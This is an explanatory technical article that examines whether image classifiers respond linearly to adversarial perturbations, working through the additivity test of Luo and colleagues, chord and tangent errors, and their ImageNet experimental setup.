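# Do image classifiers behave linearly near the objects they recognise? Testing whether responses to adversarial perturbations add up

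## Why expect an image classifier to behave linearly?

An image classifier is a program that names what a digital picture shows, such as "ostrich" or "handwritten 4". For most of the 2010s, the standard classifier was a convolutional neural network. In 2013, researchers found that these networks misclassify images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference. One explanation, published in 2014, is that the networks behave much like a weighted sum of the pixels, despite their many layers. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) tested that explanation on networks trained to recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

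### From pixels to class scores

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, giving the red, green and blue brightness at each pixel. A classifier for 1,000 kinds of object turns this list into 1,000 scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Below, x is the image and f(x) is the score of its true class.

A convolutional network computes the scores in layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights over its input and takes the weighted sum of the numbers underneath at each position. Pooling layers shrink the result, often by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. The last layers take weighted sums over everything that remains. A training algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled images until the right class tends to get the highest score.

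A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so a network that computed nothing else would be linear however many layers it had. Image classifiers are not linear partly because they apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, between layers. A ReLU is on when its input is positive, which it passes on unchanged, and off when its input is negative, which it replaces with zero. As long as a change to the image switches no ReLU on or off, and doesn't change which input is largest in any pooling window, the network is exactly a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant (an affine function). A region of images over which this holds is called a linear piece, and different pieces have different weights.

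Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities by raising e ≈ 2.718 to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The softmax never changes the ranking, but it makes each probability depend on every score. If the second score falls from 3 to 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.98 even though its score stays the same. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore used the raw scores to generate images typical of a class, because an algorithm can raise a class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores. The softmax is also nonlinear, so a test of whether the network beneath it responds linearly has to use the scores.

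The last piece of equipment is the gradient of a score with respect to the image. It is a list of 150,528 numbers, one per input, each giving the rate at which the score changes as that input changes. One backward pass through the network computes all of them. With the gradient in hand, the score of a slightly altered image x + e is approximately

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + g · e,

where g is the gradient at x and the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Simonyan and colleagues called the class score "a highly non-linear function" of the image and used this approximation anyway, to find the pixels that matter most to a given classification. There is no contradiction in that. Any smooth function looks straight from close enough. The claim that networks are "too linear" is stronger, because it needs the approximation to stay good all the way out to changes that alter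 the classification.

### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

A perturbation is an array e of small changes added to the image, and it is adversarial if someone computed it to make the network misclassify. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced the first adversarial perturbations for deep networks. They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, classified correctly, and altered them until it labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

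Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 for every image they tried. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got about half of them right.

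"Small" can mean several things, and the choice affects which perturbation an algorithm finds. Three measures of size, called norms, recur in this literature:

- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes. Divided by the number of inputs it becomes the average absolute change, or L1 norm per pixel.
- The L2 norm is ordinary distance: square the changes, add them, take the square root.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single input.

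A perturbation concentrated on one part of an image can be tiny under one norm and large under another. If a single input shifts by 100 brightness levels and the rest don't change, the L-infinity and L2 norms are both 100, but the L1 norm per pixel is less than 0.001. If all 150,528 inputs shift by one level, the L1 norm per pixel and the L-infinity norm are both 1, while the L2 norm is √150,528, or about 388.

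By 2015 there were two standard ways of computing a perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest e, in the L2 norm, for which the network assigns x + e to a chosen wrong class and every pixel stays within its legal range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser, to minimise the size of e times a constant, plus a loss that is high when the network gives the chosen class a low score. An outer search adjusts the constant to find the smallest perturbation that still succeeds. Because the problem has many local solutions, the result is an approximation to the true minimum. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives a cleaner statement of the same procedure, with the squared L2 distance as the size term.

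The other method needs only one gradient. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed the gradient of the training loss with respect to the image, kept only the sign of each entry, and changed every pixel value by the same small amount c in the direction of its sign. They named this the fast gradient sign method. Its perturbation has an L-infinity norm of exactly c, and if the loss were linear in the image, no other perturbation within that limit could raise it further. The method can therefore also be used to probe linearity, because this guarantee does not generally hold when the loss is nonlinear.

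### The linear explanation

According to a later survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), most people thought deep networks were highly non-linear when Goodfellow and colleagues wrote. Szegedy and colleagues had described adversarial images as improbable "pockets" in the space of images, perhaps distributed like the rational numbers among the reals, close to every point but almost never hit by chance. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such pockets aren't needed to explain adversarial images, because even a linear classifier is vulnerable to them if its input has enough dimensions.

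Their argument starts from a score that is a weighted sum, w · x, where w is a fixed list of weights. Add a perturbation and the score becomes

w · (x + e) = w · x + w · e.

Suppose no entry of e can exceed c in absolute value, where c is too small for a camera or an image file to record. The perturbation that raises the score most sets each entry to +c where the weight is positive and −c where it is negative. Every product in the sum is then positive, and the score rises by c times the sum of the absolute weights. Reversing all the signs lowers the score by the same amount. If there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the shift is c × m × n. Because c does not depend on n, the shift grows in proportion to n, and many negligible changes to the inputs add up to a large change in the score.

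Suppose that n = 150,528 and the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average absolute weight is then √(2/π), about 0.80, so a perturbation aligned with the signs of the weights moves the score by about 120,100 × c. If the signs of the perturbation are random instead, most of the products cancel and the typical shift is √n × c, or about 388 × c. The aligned perturbation is about 310 times as effective, although both perturbations change every input by the same amount. For an MNIST image, which has 784 inputs, the ratio is about 22.

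In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved a related result for the L2 norm. Random noise starts to change a linear classifier's output only when it is larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the number of inputs. In their worked example with 2,500 inputs, the factor was at least 15. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues had seen with noisy digits, and shows that a linear classifier is enough to produce the effect.

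This arithmetic only compares aligned changes with random ones. It does not by itself show that an imperceptible change outweighs the image's original score, w · x. That depends on how strongly the image aligns with the weights, which has to be measured.

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that deep networks resemble w · x because of how people build them. Straight-line responses make a network easier to train, because the gradient does not fade away, so designers choose components that respond this way. ReLUs are linear whenever they are on. Maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, are linear until a different sum becomes the largest. Designers even tune sigmoid units, whose response is an S-shaped curve, to spend most of their time on the nearly straight middle part. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that these choices make networks too linear to resist a perturbation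 designed for a linear model.

### Goodfellow's evidence

The first evidence was that the fast gradient sign method works. The table gives the results Goodfellow and colleagues reported. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Confidence is the average probability the classifier assigned to its wrong answers.

| Classifier | Images | c | Error rate | Confidence when wrong |
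|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scores with softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The control, in the last row, is a network of radial basis function (RBF) units. An RBF unit responds only to inputs close to a stored template, so it is about as far from linear as a simple unit can be. The attack still caused errors, but the network's confidence fell from 60.6% on clean images to almost zero on the attacked images it misclassified. The linear and near-linear models stayed confident on their errors.

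These error rates support linearity less than they seem to. A step along the signs of the gradient can also succeed on a curved function, as long as the function keeps changing in roughly the same direction. The step was also large, since c = 0.25 is a quarter of the distance from blank paper to full ink. People can still read such digits easily, but they can see the change. The dimension argument is weaker here too, because there are only 784 inputs across which small changes can add up. For ImageNet, the large collection of photographs on which AlexNet was trained, Goodfellow and colleagues gave one example, in which a change of c = 0.007 altered the answer of a network called GoogLeNet.

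Goodfellow and colleagues found more direct evidence using a maxout network with ordinary training and one MNIST image, a 4. They moved the image along the gradient-sign direction by varying c from negative to positive values, and plotted all ten class scores, before the softmax, against c. The curves were "conspicuously piecewise linear". The network classified the image correctly only in a band around the original. Outside that band, the wrong classifications were stable over wide ranges of c, and the scores grew more and more extreme. At least along this line, adversarial images fill long unbroken stretches, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they sit in tiny isolated pockets.

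Part of the result follows from the network's design. A maxout network consists of weighted sums and maxima, so its scores along any straight line must form straight segments joined at kinks. The plot shows segments long enough to notice by eye, which the design does not guarantee, but only for one digit, one direction and one small network. Researchers dispute whether closer measurement supports this result. For example, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports many linear pieces between an image and its adversarial version.

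### What the explanation predicts

If the scores are linear, scaling up an adversarial perturbation should keep it adversarial. In a linear model, the wrong class's score minus the true class's score changes at a constant rate as the perturbation grows. This difference is negative for the clean image and positive once the network misclassifies it, so it must keep rising as the same perturbation is scaled up further. Under the "pockets" picture, a larger perturbation could easily return the image to a region that the network classifies correctly.

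If classifiers behave linearly, perturbations should also transfer from one network to another, provided that networks trained for the same task end up with similar effective weights. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that they do, because all of them come to resemble the linear classifier that would be learned from the same data. A perturbation aligned with one network's weights would then be at least partly aligned with another's. A perturbation computed for one image should also work on other images, because the weights in a truly linear model do not depend on the image.

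Szegedy and colleagues had already measured what happens when adversarial perturbations are enlarged and when they are applied to other networks. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and a third network on the second. They computed perturbations of MNIST test images against the first network, with an average standard deviation of about 0.06, and then enlarged them to 0.1. The first network misclassified all the images at both perturbation sizes, as linearity predicts. With the enlargement, the second network's error on the same images rose from 26.2% to 98%, and the third's from 5.9% to 43%. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused errors of less than 3%. The perturbations clearly transferred to the other networks, but rather poorly at their original size.

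Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether different models give the same wrong answers. They generated adversarial images using a deep maxout network and showed them to a linear softmax classifier and to an RBF network, which is strongly non-linear. When the maxout network and the linear classifier both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%. The deep network's mistakes therefore resemble those of a linear model much more than those of a strongly non-linear one. But the RBF network still agreed more than half the time, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain every shared mistake.

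### Why ImageNet was a harder test

Nearly all of this evidence came from small, tidy images. Luo and colleagues objected that in MNIST and CIFAR the object is always centred, at the same scale and in the same orientation. A fixed set of pixel weights can then classify many images correctly, since the stroke that distinguishes a 4 from a 9 falls on roughly the same pixels every time. One of the purely linear classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST misread only 7.4% of the test digits. A deep network trained on such data could plausibly have learnt something close to a linear rule.

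ImageNet photographs are much less orderly. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version used in the annual recognition contest, which has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, 120 of them breeds of dog. The images were collected from Flickr and search engines. In the average class, the object covers 35.8% of the picture, with background filling the rest, and there are 1.61 instances of it per image. The object may be anywhere in the picture.

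A fixed weighted sum handles this poorly. The pixels that show a whippet's head in one photograph can show grass in the next, but a fixed sum gives each pixel the same weight in both. A network that recognises the whippet in both has to respond to the same pixels differently depending on the rest of the image. If it is linear at all, its weights must vary from one photograph to another, and tests on centred digits were very unlikely to show this.

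## What does the equation f(x+e) = f(x) + f(e) test?

Luo and colleagues turned the linear explanation into an equation that they could check one photograph at a time. They ran a network on the image x, on the altered image x + e, and on the perturbation e alone, as if e were a picture in its own right. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, then

f(x + e) = w · x + w · e = f(x) + f(e),

so the scores of the image and the perturbation must add up to the score of the altered image. This property is additivity. The additivity error, |f(x + e) − f(x) − f(e)|, is the amount by which it fails.

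Additivity can fail badly even when a network's score falls in a straight line from x to x + e, so a failure doesn't by itself show that the network is nonlinear between those points.

### Linear, affine and locally linear scores

People use "linear" for at least three properties of a score, and only one of them guarantees additivity.

| Property | Formula | Effect of adding e to x | Additivity |
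|---|---|---|---|
| Linear everywhere | f(x) = w · x | w · e | Holds |
| Affine everywhere | f(x) = w · x + b | w · e | Fails by b |
| Locally linear at x | f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + g · e for small e | about g · e | May hold or fail |

For an affine score, the left side of the equation comes to w · x + w · e + b, while the right side comes to w · x + w · e + 2b, because f(x) and f(e) each contain the constant b. Since b is the score of an image made entirely of zeros, the remedy is to subtract that score once:

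f(x + e) − f(x) = f(e) − f(0).

Luo and colleagues compared f(x + e) − f(x) with f(e), so their error includes the score the network gives to a blank input. A constant would not weaken the linear explanation, whose argument about many small changes adding up depends only on w · e. It would also be easy to recognise, because an affine score has the same additivity error, |b|, for every image and perturbation. An error that varies from image to image rules out an affine score as well as a linear one.

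Local linearity is a much weaker claim, and it implies nothing about f(e). Since f(e) is f(0 + e), the difference f(e) − f(0) is the effect of adding the perturbation to a blank image, while f(x + e) − f(x) is the effect of adding it to the photograph. Local linearity at x concerns only the photograph. The score may change linearly around both images, but with weights g around x and completely different weights around the blank image.

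Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, expressed the weights at x as the product of all the layers' weight matrices, with the slope of each unit's response at x inserted between one matrix and the next. A ReLU's slope is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so the product keeps only the routes from pixel to score that pass entirely through units that are on. A different image switches on different units, so its weights are different.

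### Biases and the blank image

The constant b comes from biases, which are fixed numbers that the units add to their weighted sums. If only the output layer has a bias, f(0) equals that bias, as *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) notes. If earlier layers have biases too, f(0) also depends on how the later layers transform them.

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*, fed a blank (all-zero) image to several ImageNet classifiers, and every one gave higher scores to some classes than to others. The researchers also dimmed the validation photographs by multiplying all the pixel values by a number below 1. A ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, classified 75.37% of the original images correctly and 3.39% at a multiplier of 0.025. At 0.001, the input was so close to zero that the biases determined the answer, and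 accuracy fell to 0.10%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

As the perturbation e shrinks towards zero, f(x + e) − f(x) also shrinks to zero, but f(e) approaches f(0). The additivity error therefore approaches |f(0)|, no matter how close to linear the score is near x.

The size of f(0) is rather arbitrary for two further reasons. First, adding 10 to every class score changes no softmax probability or prediction, yet it raises f(e) by 10 and leaves f(x + e) − f(x) unchanged. Second, the position of zero is a convention. Many classifiers subtract an average colour or an average image from the input, so an array of zeros represents a greyish picture in one network and a black one in another. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that shifting every input by a constant array, and correcting the first layer's biases to match, gives a network with the same outputs and gradients.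 Suppose the original score is w · x and the shift is m. If x now denotes the shifted input, the score becomes w · x − w · m, and the added constant makes an exactly additive network fail the test.

Removing the biases would make f(0) = 0, but it would not make a network additive. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) proves that ReLU networks without biases satisfy f(cx) = c f(x) for every c above 0, a property called positive homogeneity. This holds because doubling the input, for example, doubles every weighted sum and leaves every ReLU in the same state. But a positively homogeneous function need not be additive. For a single pixel x, the score ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x. Doubling x doubles the score, but the scores of 1 and −1 add up to 2, while the score of 1 + (−1) is 0. *Approximating Positive Homogeneous Functions with Scale Invariant Neural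 Networks* (2023) builds the L1 norm of a whole image in the same way, with two ReLUs per input. In a ReLU network without biases, additivity is guaranteed only in special cases, such as when e is a positive multiple of x, which increases the image's contrast and looks nothing like an adversarial perturbation.

The networks in Luo's experiment fall between these cases. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, set all the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. Most stopped working because they use batch normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales each unit's responses and so acts as a large bias. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and the VGG networks, the three designs Luo and colleagues used, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, apart from one variant distributed with the Caffe software (the paper's text and its supplement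 name different ones). So biases have little effect on how these networks rank the classes for an ordinary photograph. This does not carry over to f(e), because a faint perturbation produces far smaller weighted sums while the biases stay the same size.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider an "image" of two pixels, x1 and x2, and a network with two ReLUs:

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2 − 1) + 0.5.

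Let x = (3, 2) and e = (−0.5, 0.5). Both ReLUs are on at x, with outputs of 2 and 1, so f(x) = 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. The altered image is (2.5, 2.5). Both ReLUs are still on, each with an output of 1.5, so the score is 3 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. The perturbation lowers the score by 1.5.

When the perturbation is the only input, both ReLUs are off because −0.5 and 0.5 are both below 1, so f(e) = 0.5. The blank image (0, 0) also switches both off, so f(0) = 0.5 too. Additivity predicts that the altered image's score will rise from 3.5 to 3.5 + 0.5 = 4.0, but it actually falls to 2.0. Subtracting f(0) helps only a little, because f(e) − f(0) = 0 and the corrected equation therefore predicts no change.

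The gradient at x gives the correct value of f(x + e). With both ReLUs on, raising x1 by 1 raises the score by 2, and raising x2 by 1 lowers it by 1, so g = (2, −1). Then g · e = −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, and the predicted score is 2.0. The network is exactly linear near x, yet it fails the additivity test with an error of 2.0.

In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) proved that every score in a ReLU network equals g · x plus a remainder. The remainder is the sum of all the biases, each multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with it. It is constant within a linear piece but can change from one piece to the next. In the small network it is −2 + 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 near x. Near the blank image it is 0.5, because the biases of units that are off have no effect. Both the weights and the constant differ between the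 two places, so no single b could make the equation hold.

The table follows the score as the same perturbation grows. The linear prediction uses the gradient at x throughout.

| Input | ReLUs that are on | Score | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = (3, 2) | both | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| x + e = (2.5, 2.5) | both | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| x + 3e = (1.5, 3.5) | both | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| x + 5e = (0.5, 4.5) | only the one for x2 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
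| x + 6e = (0, 5) | only the one for x2 | −3.5 | −5.5 |

Each added e lowers the score by 1.5 until x + 4e, where the first pixel reaches 1 and its ReLU switches off. After that, each e lowers the score by only 0.5. Luo and colleagues explained the flattening of their measured curves the same way, arguing that a larger perturbation switches off more ReLUs, so its effect grows more slowly. A perturbation can also switch ReLUs on and make the curve steeper.

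Real networks have millions of units, so bends come much more often. AlexNet and GoogLeNet also use local response normalisation, which divides each unit's response by a quantity that depends on neighbouring responses. Their scores are therefore slightly curved even where no ReLU changes state. VGG, the third design, has no such step, so its scores are made of straight pieces like those of the small network.

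### Chord error and tangent error

Testing local linearity requires a measure that leaves f(e) out. The tangent error is the distance between the score and the prediction made with the gradient at x:

|f(x + e) − f(x) − g · e|.

In the small network it is 0 at x + 3e and 1.0 at x + 5e.

Luo and colleagues did not use the gradient. They took the minimum perturbation e*, doubled it, and drew a straight line between the scores at x and at x + 2e*. The point x + e* lies halfway along, where the height of the line is the average of the two end scores. The chord error is the distance from the true score to that average:

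|f(x + e*) − (f(x) + f(x + 2e*)) / 2| = |f(x) − 2f(x + e*) + f(x + 2e*)| / 2.

The expression between the bars on the right is a second difference. It equals the change in score from adding e* the second time, f(x + 2e*) − f(x + e*), minus the change from adding it the first time, f(x + e*) − f(x). The chord error is half the absolute value of this difference, so it is zero if both additions change the score by the same amount.

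Unlike the additivity error, both measures stay the same if we add a constant to the score or change which image counts as zero.

The two measures agree when the score bends gently enough to be treated as quadratic along this line, p + qt + rt², where t is the number of times e* has been added. The tangent at t = 0 predicts p + q for t = 1. The true score is p + q + r, so the tangent error is |r|. The ends of the chord, at t = 0 and t = 2, have heights p and p + 2q + 4r. Their average is p + q + 2r, which misses the true score by |r| in the opposite direction.

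For other shapes, the tangent and chord errors can disagree completely. In the small network with e* = 3e, the tangent error is zero because the score is linear from x to x + 3e. The chord runs from 3.5 at x to −3.5 at x + 6e, so its value at x + 3e is 0, but the true score there is −1.0. The chord error is therefore 1.0, and it comes entirely from a bend in the score beyond x + 3e.

The opposite case is more worrying for Luo's conclusion. The score could follow an S-shaped curve, symmetric about e*, that is nearly flat at first, falls steeply around x + e*, and then is nearly flat again. The score at e* would lie midway between the scores at the two ends, so the chord error would be zero although the curve is far from straight. The tangent error would be large, because the gradient on the flat part doesn't reflect the steep fall. Measuring the distance from the chord at a few other points,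 such as half of e*, would also reveal the S-shape, which the midpoint alone cannot do.

The chord also has an advantage over the additivity equation because it passes through the true score at x + 2e*, so it already reflects the network's response to this perturbation on this photograph. If the score only falls or only rises between x and x + 2e*, the chord error cannot exceed half of the total change, however much the score curves. The additivity error has no such limit. A chord error far below the additivity error is therefore good evidence that f(e) is a poor guide to the change, but weaker evidence that the score follows a straight line.

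The tangent error can also mislead. The gradient at x describes the score only on the linear piece that contains x, and Etmann and colleagues remark that this piece typically ends before the classification changes. If the score zigzags finely around a straight trend, the gradient may give the slope of one small zigzag, which would make the tangent error large even though the trend is straight. Reporting both errors would guard against both mistakes.

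Each of these numbers also describes a single direction. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) uses a stricter measure, the largest tangent error over all perturbations up to a given L-infinity norm, but applies it to the training loss, not to a class score.

### Why the softmax comes off first

Luo and colleagues removed the softmax before testing because it could distort the result. With the softmax in place, no classifier could satisfy the equation for every class. The probabilities over all the classes add up to 1, so summing the equation over the classes would give 1 on the left and 2 on the right.

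The softmax also distorts tests of local linearity. Suppose two classes have scores that are exactly linear in the perturbation, and the true class leads by 8 at x, ties at x + e* and trails by 8 at x + 2e*. Its probability goes from 0.9997 to 0.5 to 0.0003. This is the symmetric S-curve again, so the chord error is zero, but the gradient at x predicts a probability of 0.997 at x + e*, which is almost 0.5 too high. The scores are linear by construction, so both results reflect the softmax rather than the network.

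Taking the logarithm doesn't remove the curvature that the softmax adds. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, and in this example it rises by about 0.7 over the first e* and by 7.3 over the second. A measurement of the loss, like that of Qin and colleagues, therefore combines the curvature of the network with that of the softmax.

### How large is a large error?

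Luo and colleagues reported their errors in raw score units, which have no fixed scale. Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by 10 makes every score and every error ten times as large without changing the predicted classes. When Grabska-Barwińska removed the biases from AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG, the new scores were very nearly the old ones multiplied by a constant below 1. The scale of the scores also differs between trained networks. VGG-16 gave one photograph of a gazelle a gazelle score of 23.7, while ResNet-50 gave it 18.3.

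One natural scale for an error is the change that the perturbation causes, |f(x + e) − f(x)|. Dividing by this change removes the units and gives a baseline, since predicting no change in the score has a relative error of exactly 1. In the small network, the additivity error at x + e is 2.0 and the change is 1.5, so the relative error is 1.33, which is worse than predicting no change. At x + 5e, the tangent error is 1.0 and the change is 6.5, so the relative error is 0.15, which most people would call a decent approximation.

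The other scale is the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The network's answer depends on differences between scores, as Etmann and colleagues stress, so an error in one score matters only if it is large enough to change one of those differences. They use the margin to predict how far an image is from being misclassified. For each other class, they divide the true class's lead in score by the L2 norm of the difference between the two classes' gradients. The smallest result is the predicted distance, and it is exact if the linear piece around x extends that far.

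If the small network has a rival class with a constant score of 1.0, the margin at x is 2.5. The difference between the gradients is (2, −1), which has length √5, so the predicted distance is 2.5 / √5, or about 1.12. The closest misclassified images do lie just beyond (2, 2.5), which is that far from x. Both ReLUs are still on there. The bend at x + 4e, which produced a tangent error of 1.0 at x + 5e, does not affect this prediction. Along e, the true class loses its lead before x + 2e.

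## How was the test run on ImageNet networks, and at what perturbation sizes?

Luo and colleagues tested three trained networks on photographs from ImageNet, using two kinds of adversarial perturbation. For each photograph, they fixed the pattern of the perturbation, varied its size, and recorded how the score of the true class changed. The largest perturbations were plainly visible, and even some of the fainter ones exceed the limits that researchers set for ImageNet today.

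### Photographs, networks and the top-5 rule

The photographs came from the 50,000-image validation set of the 2012 ImageNet contest (ILSVRC 2012), which also supplies a hand-drawn box around the object in each. Luo and colleagues used trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG from Caffe, an open-source library for neural networks, without further training. They resized each whole photograph to 227 × 227 pixels for AlexNet and 224 × 224 for the other two. In the main tests, each network processed the whole image once. Researchers often average the scores over several crops of an image instead, which improves accuracy.

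An answer counted as correct if the true class had one of the five highest scores. By this top-5 rule, AlexNet classified 78.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly, VGG 85.4% and GoogLeNet 87.4%.

Under this rule, a perturbation causes an error only if it pushes the true class below five other classes, so the minimum perturbation e* is usually larger than it would be if only the top answer counted.

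The top-5 rule also weakens the prediction that an enlarged adversarial perturbation stays adversarial. In a linear network, this is guaranteed only if the true class started in first place. If it started in third place, the two classes above it may lose their lead as the perturbation grows, and the true class can then return to the top five. According to OpenVINO's *caffenet* specification, a close variant of AlexNet has a top-1 accuracy of 56.7% and a top-5 accuracy of 79.9%, so in about 29% of its correct top-5 answers, some other class had the highest score.

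Luo's histograms of the additivity and chord errors include only photographs that the network classified correctly before perturbation. If the photographs came from the whole validation set, about 39,200 remained for AlexNet, 42,700 for VGG and 43,700 for GoogLeNet.

### Computing the two perturbations

Luo and colleagues called their two perturbations BFGS and Sign. Both only approximate the true minimum.

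BFGS adapts the optimisation of Szegedy and colleagues, who minimised the L2 norm and aimed for a chosen wrong class. Luo and colleagues used the L1 norm and accepted any error. Their optimiser, L-BFGS, looked for the perturbation with the smallest value of

η × (L1 norm of e) + loss, with η = 10⁻⁶,

while keeping each pixel within fixed limits. The loss is the score of the true class as long as that class is in the top five, and zero once it drops out. The optimiser therefore has a reason to lower the score until the network makes an error. After that only the first term remains, which favours a smaller perturbation. Luo and colleagues described this as a hinge loss, although a standard hinge slopes down to zero and theirs drops there abruptly.

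The weight of 10⁻⁶ is small, but it multiplies a sum over about 150,000 inputs. If a perturbation changes each input by 5 brightness levels on average, its L1 norm is 5 × 150,528 = 752,640, and the first term is about 0.75. That is a substantial penalty if the loss is a probability between 0 and 1, but a minor one if the loss is a raw score, which can exceed 20. Luo and colleagues don't say outright which they used, but they report that L-BFGS failed on about 0.5% of the images, all of which had a "classification score" above 0.9. A cut-off of 0.9 makes sense for a probability but would be odd for a raw score, so the softmax was probably still in place at this stage.

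For the images on which L-BFGS failed, the researchers stopped it after one iteration and used the perturbation it had reached. For every image, they then used a line search to find e*, the smallest multiple of the perturbation that still caused an error.

Sign is the fast gradient sign method followed by a line search for the smallest step that causes an error. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same step size for every image, but here each image has its own. If the loss was a probability, the perturbation has the same pattern as theirs, because the usual training loss rises whenever the probability of the true class falls. If the loss was a raw score, the pattern doesn't depend on the scores of the other classes.

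Sign takes its direction from the gradient at the original photograph, so it tests whether the slope there persists at larger perturbations. L-BFGS also uses gradients at altered versions of the photograph, and the score need not fall especially steeply at the start of its final direction. Both methods choose directions meant to lower the true class's score, so the results don't show how the score responds to an arbitrary change in the image.

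Both algorithms nearly always succeeded. When each image received its own minimum perturbation, top-5 accuracy fell to 0.5–1.0% for BFGS, depending on the network, and to less than 0.1% for Sign.

### Varying the size while keeping the pattern

The sweep works like this for one photograph x and one network:

1. Compute a perturbation with BFGS or Sign and divide it by its norm. This gives a pattern d of size 1.
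2. Choose a size r and set e = r × d.
3. Run the network, without its softmax, on x, on x + e and on e alone.
4. Record f(x + e) − f(x) and f(e), both for the true class.
5. Repeat with other values of r, and mark the size at which the true class first leaves the top five.

If the network were additive, the two recorded curves would coincide. Luo and colleagues plotted them for a few photographs and found no relation between the curves. They then used the scores at x, x + e* and x + 2e* to calculate the chord error for many photographs.

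In the curves, perturbation size is given as a norm, while the chord error uses multiples of each photograph's own e*. The chord is therefore shorter for images that are easier to fool. A norm of 5 may be ten times the minimum perturbation for one photograph and too small to cause an error in another.

### What a norm of 15 means

Luo and colleagues measured BFGS perturbations by their L1 norm per pixel and Sign perturbations by their L-infinity norm. BFGS caused more errors on average than Sign when the two had equal L1 norm per pixel, and fewer when they had equal L-infinity norm.

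Sign changes every input by the same amount, so the two norms are equal. A BFGS perturbation lies mostly on the object, and its largest change is much bigger than its average change.

The researchers inspected a few hundred altered images to estimate the size at which a perturbation becomes slightly visible. In the L1 norm per pixel, the threshold was about 15 for both Sign and BFGS. In the L-infinity norm, it was about 15 for Sign and about 100 for BFGS. They called these rough estimates that depend heavily on the image and the network, and they reported no experiment with independent viewers.

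The two BFGS thresholds also show that the perturbation is uneven. An object in ImageNet typically takes up 35.8% of the picture. If the perturbation covered only that area, with equal strength throughout, an average change of 15 over the whole picture would correspond to a largest change of about 42. The actual figure is more than twice that, so the perturbation must be concentrated on parts of the object or on a few strongly altered pixels.

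Luo and colleagues gave no units for these sizes, but they must be brightness levels from 0 to 255, because an L-infinity norm of 100 would make no sense on a scale from 0 to 1. Caffe's classification example also rescales images to 0–255 before passing them to its AlexNet-style model. Dividing the sizes by 255 converts them to the 0–1 scale that most researchers now use.

The L1 norm "per pixel" cannot be the sum of the red, green and blue changes at each pixel. If it were, the Sign perturbation's L1 norm per pixel would be three times its L-infinity norm, but Luo and colleagues report that the two thresholds are equal.

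| Brightness levels | On the 0–1 scale | Where the size occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.016 | Current L-infinity limit for ImageNet |
| 5.3 | 0.021 | Size at which Luo and colleagues gave exact accuracies |
| 8 | 0.031 | Current L-infinity limit for CIFAR-10 |
| 15 | 0.059 | Visibility threshold for Sign (both norms) and BFGS (L1 per pixel) |
| 100 | 0.392 | Visibility threshold for BFGS (L-infinity) |

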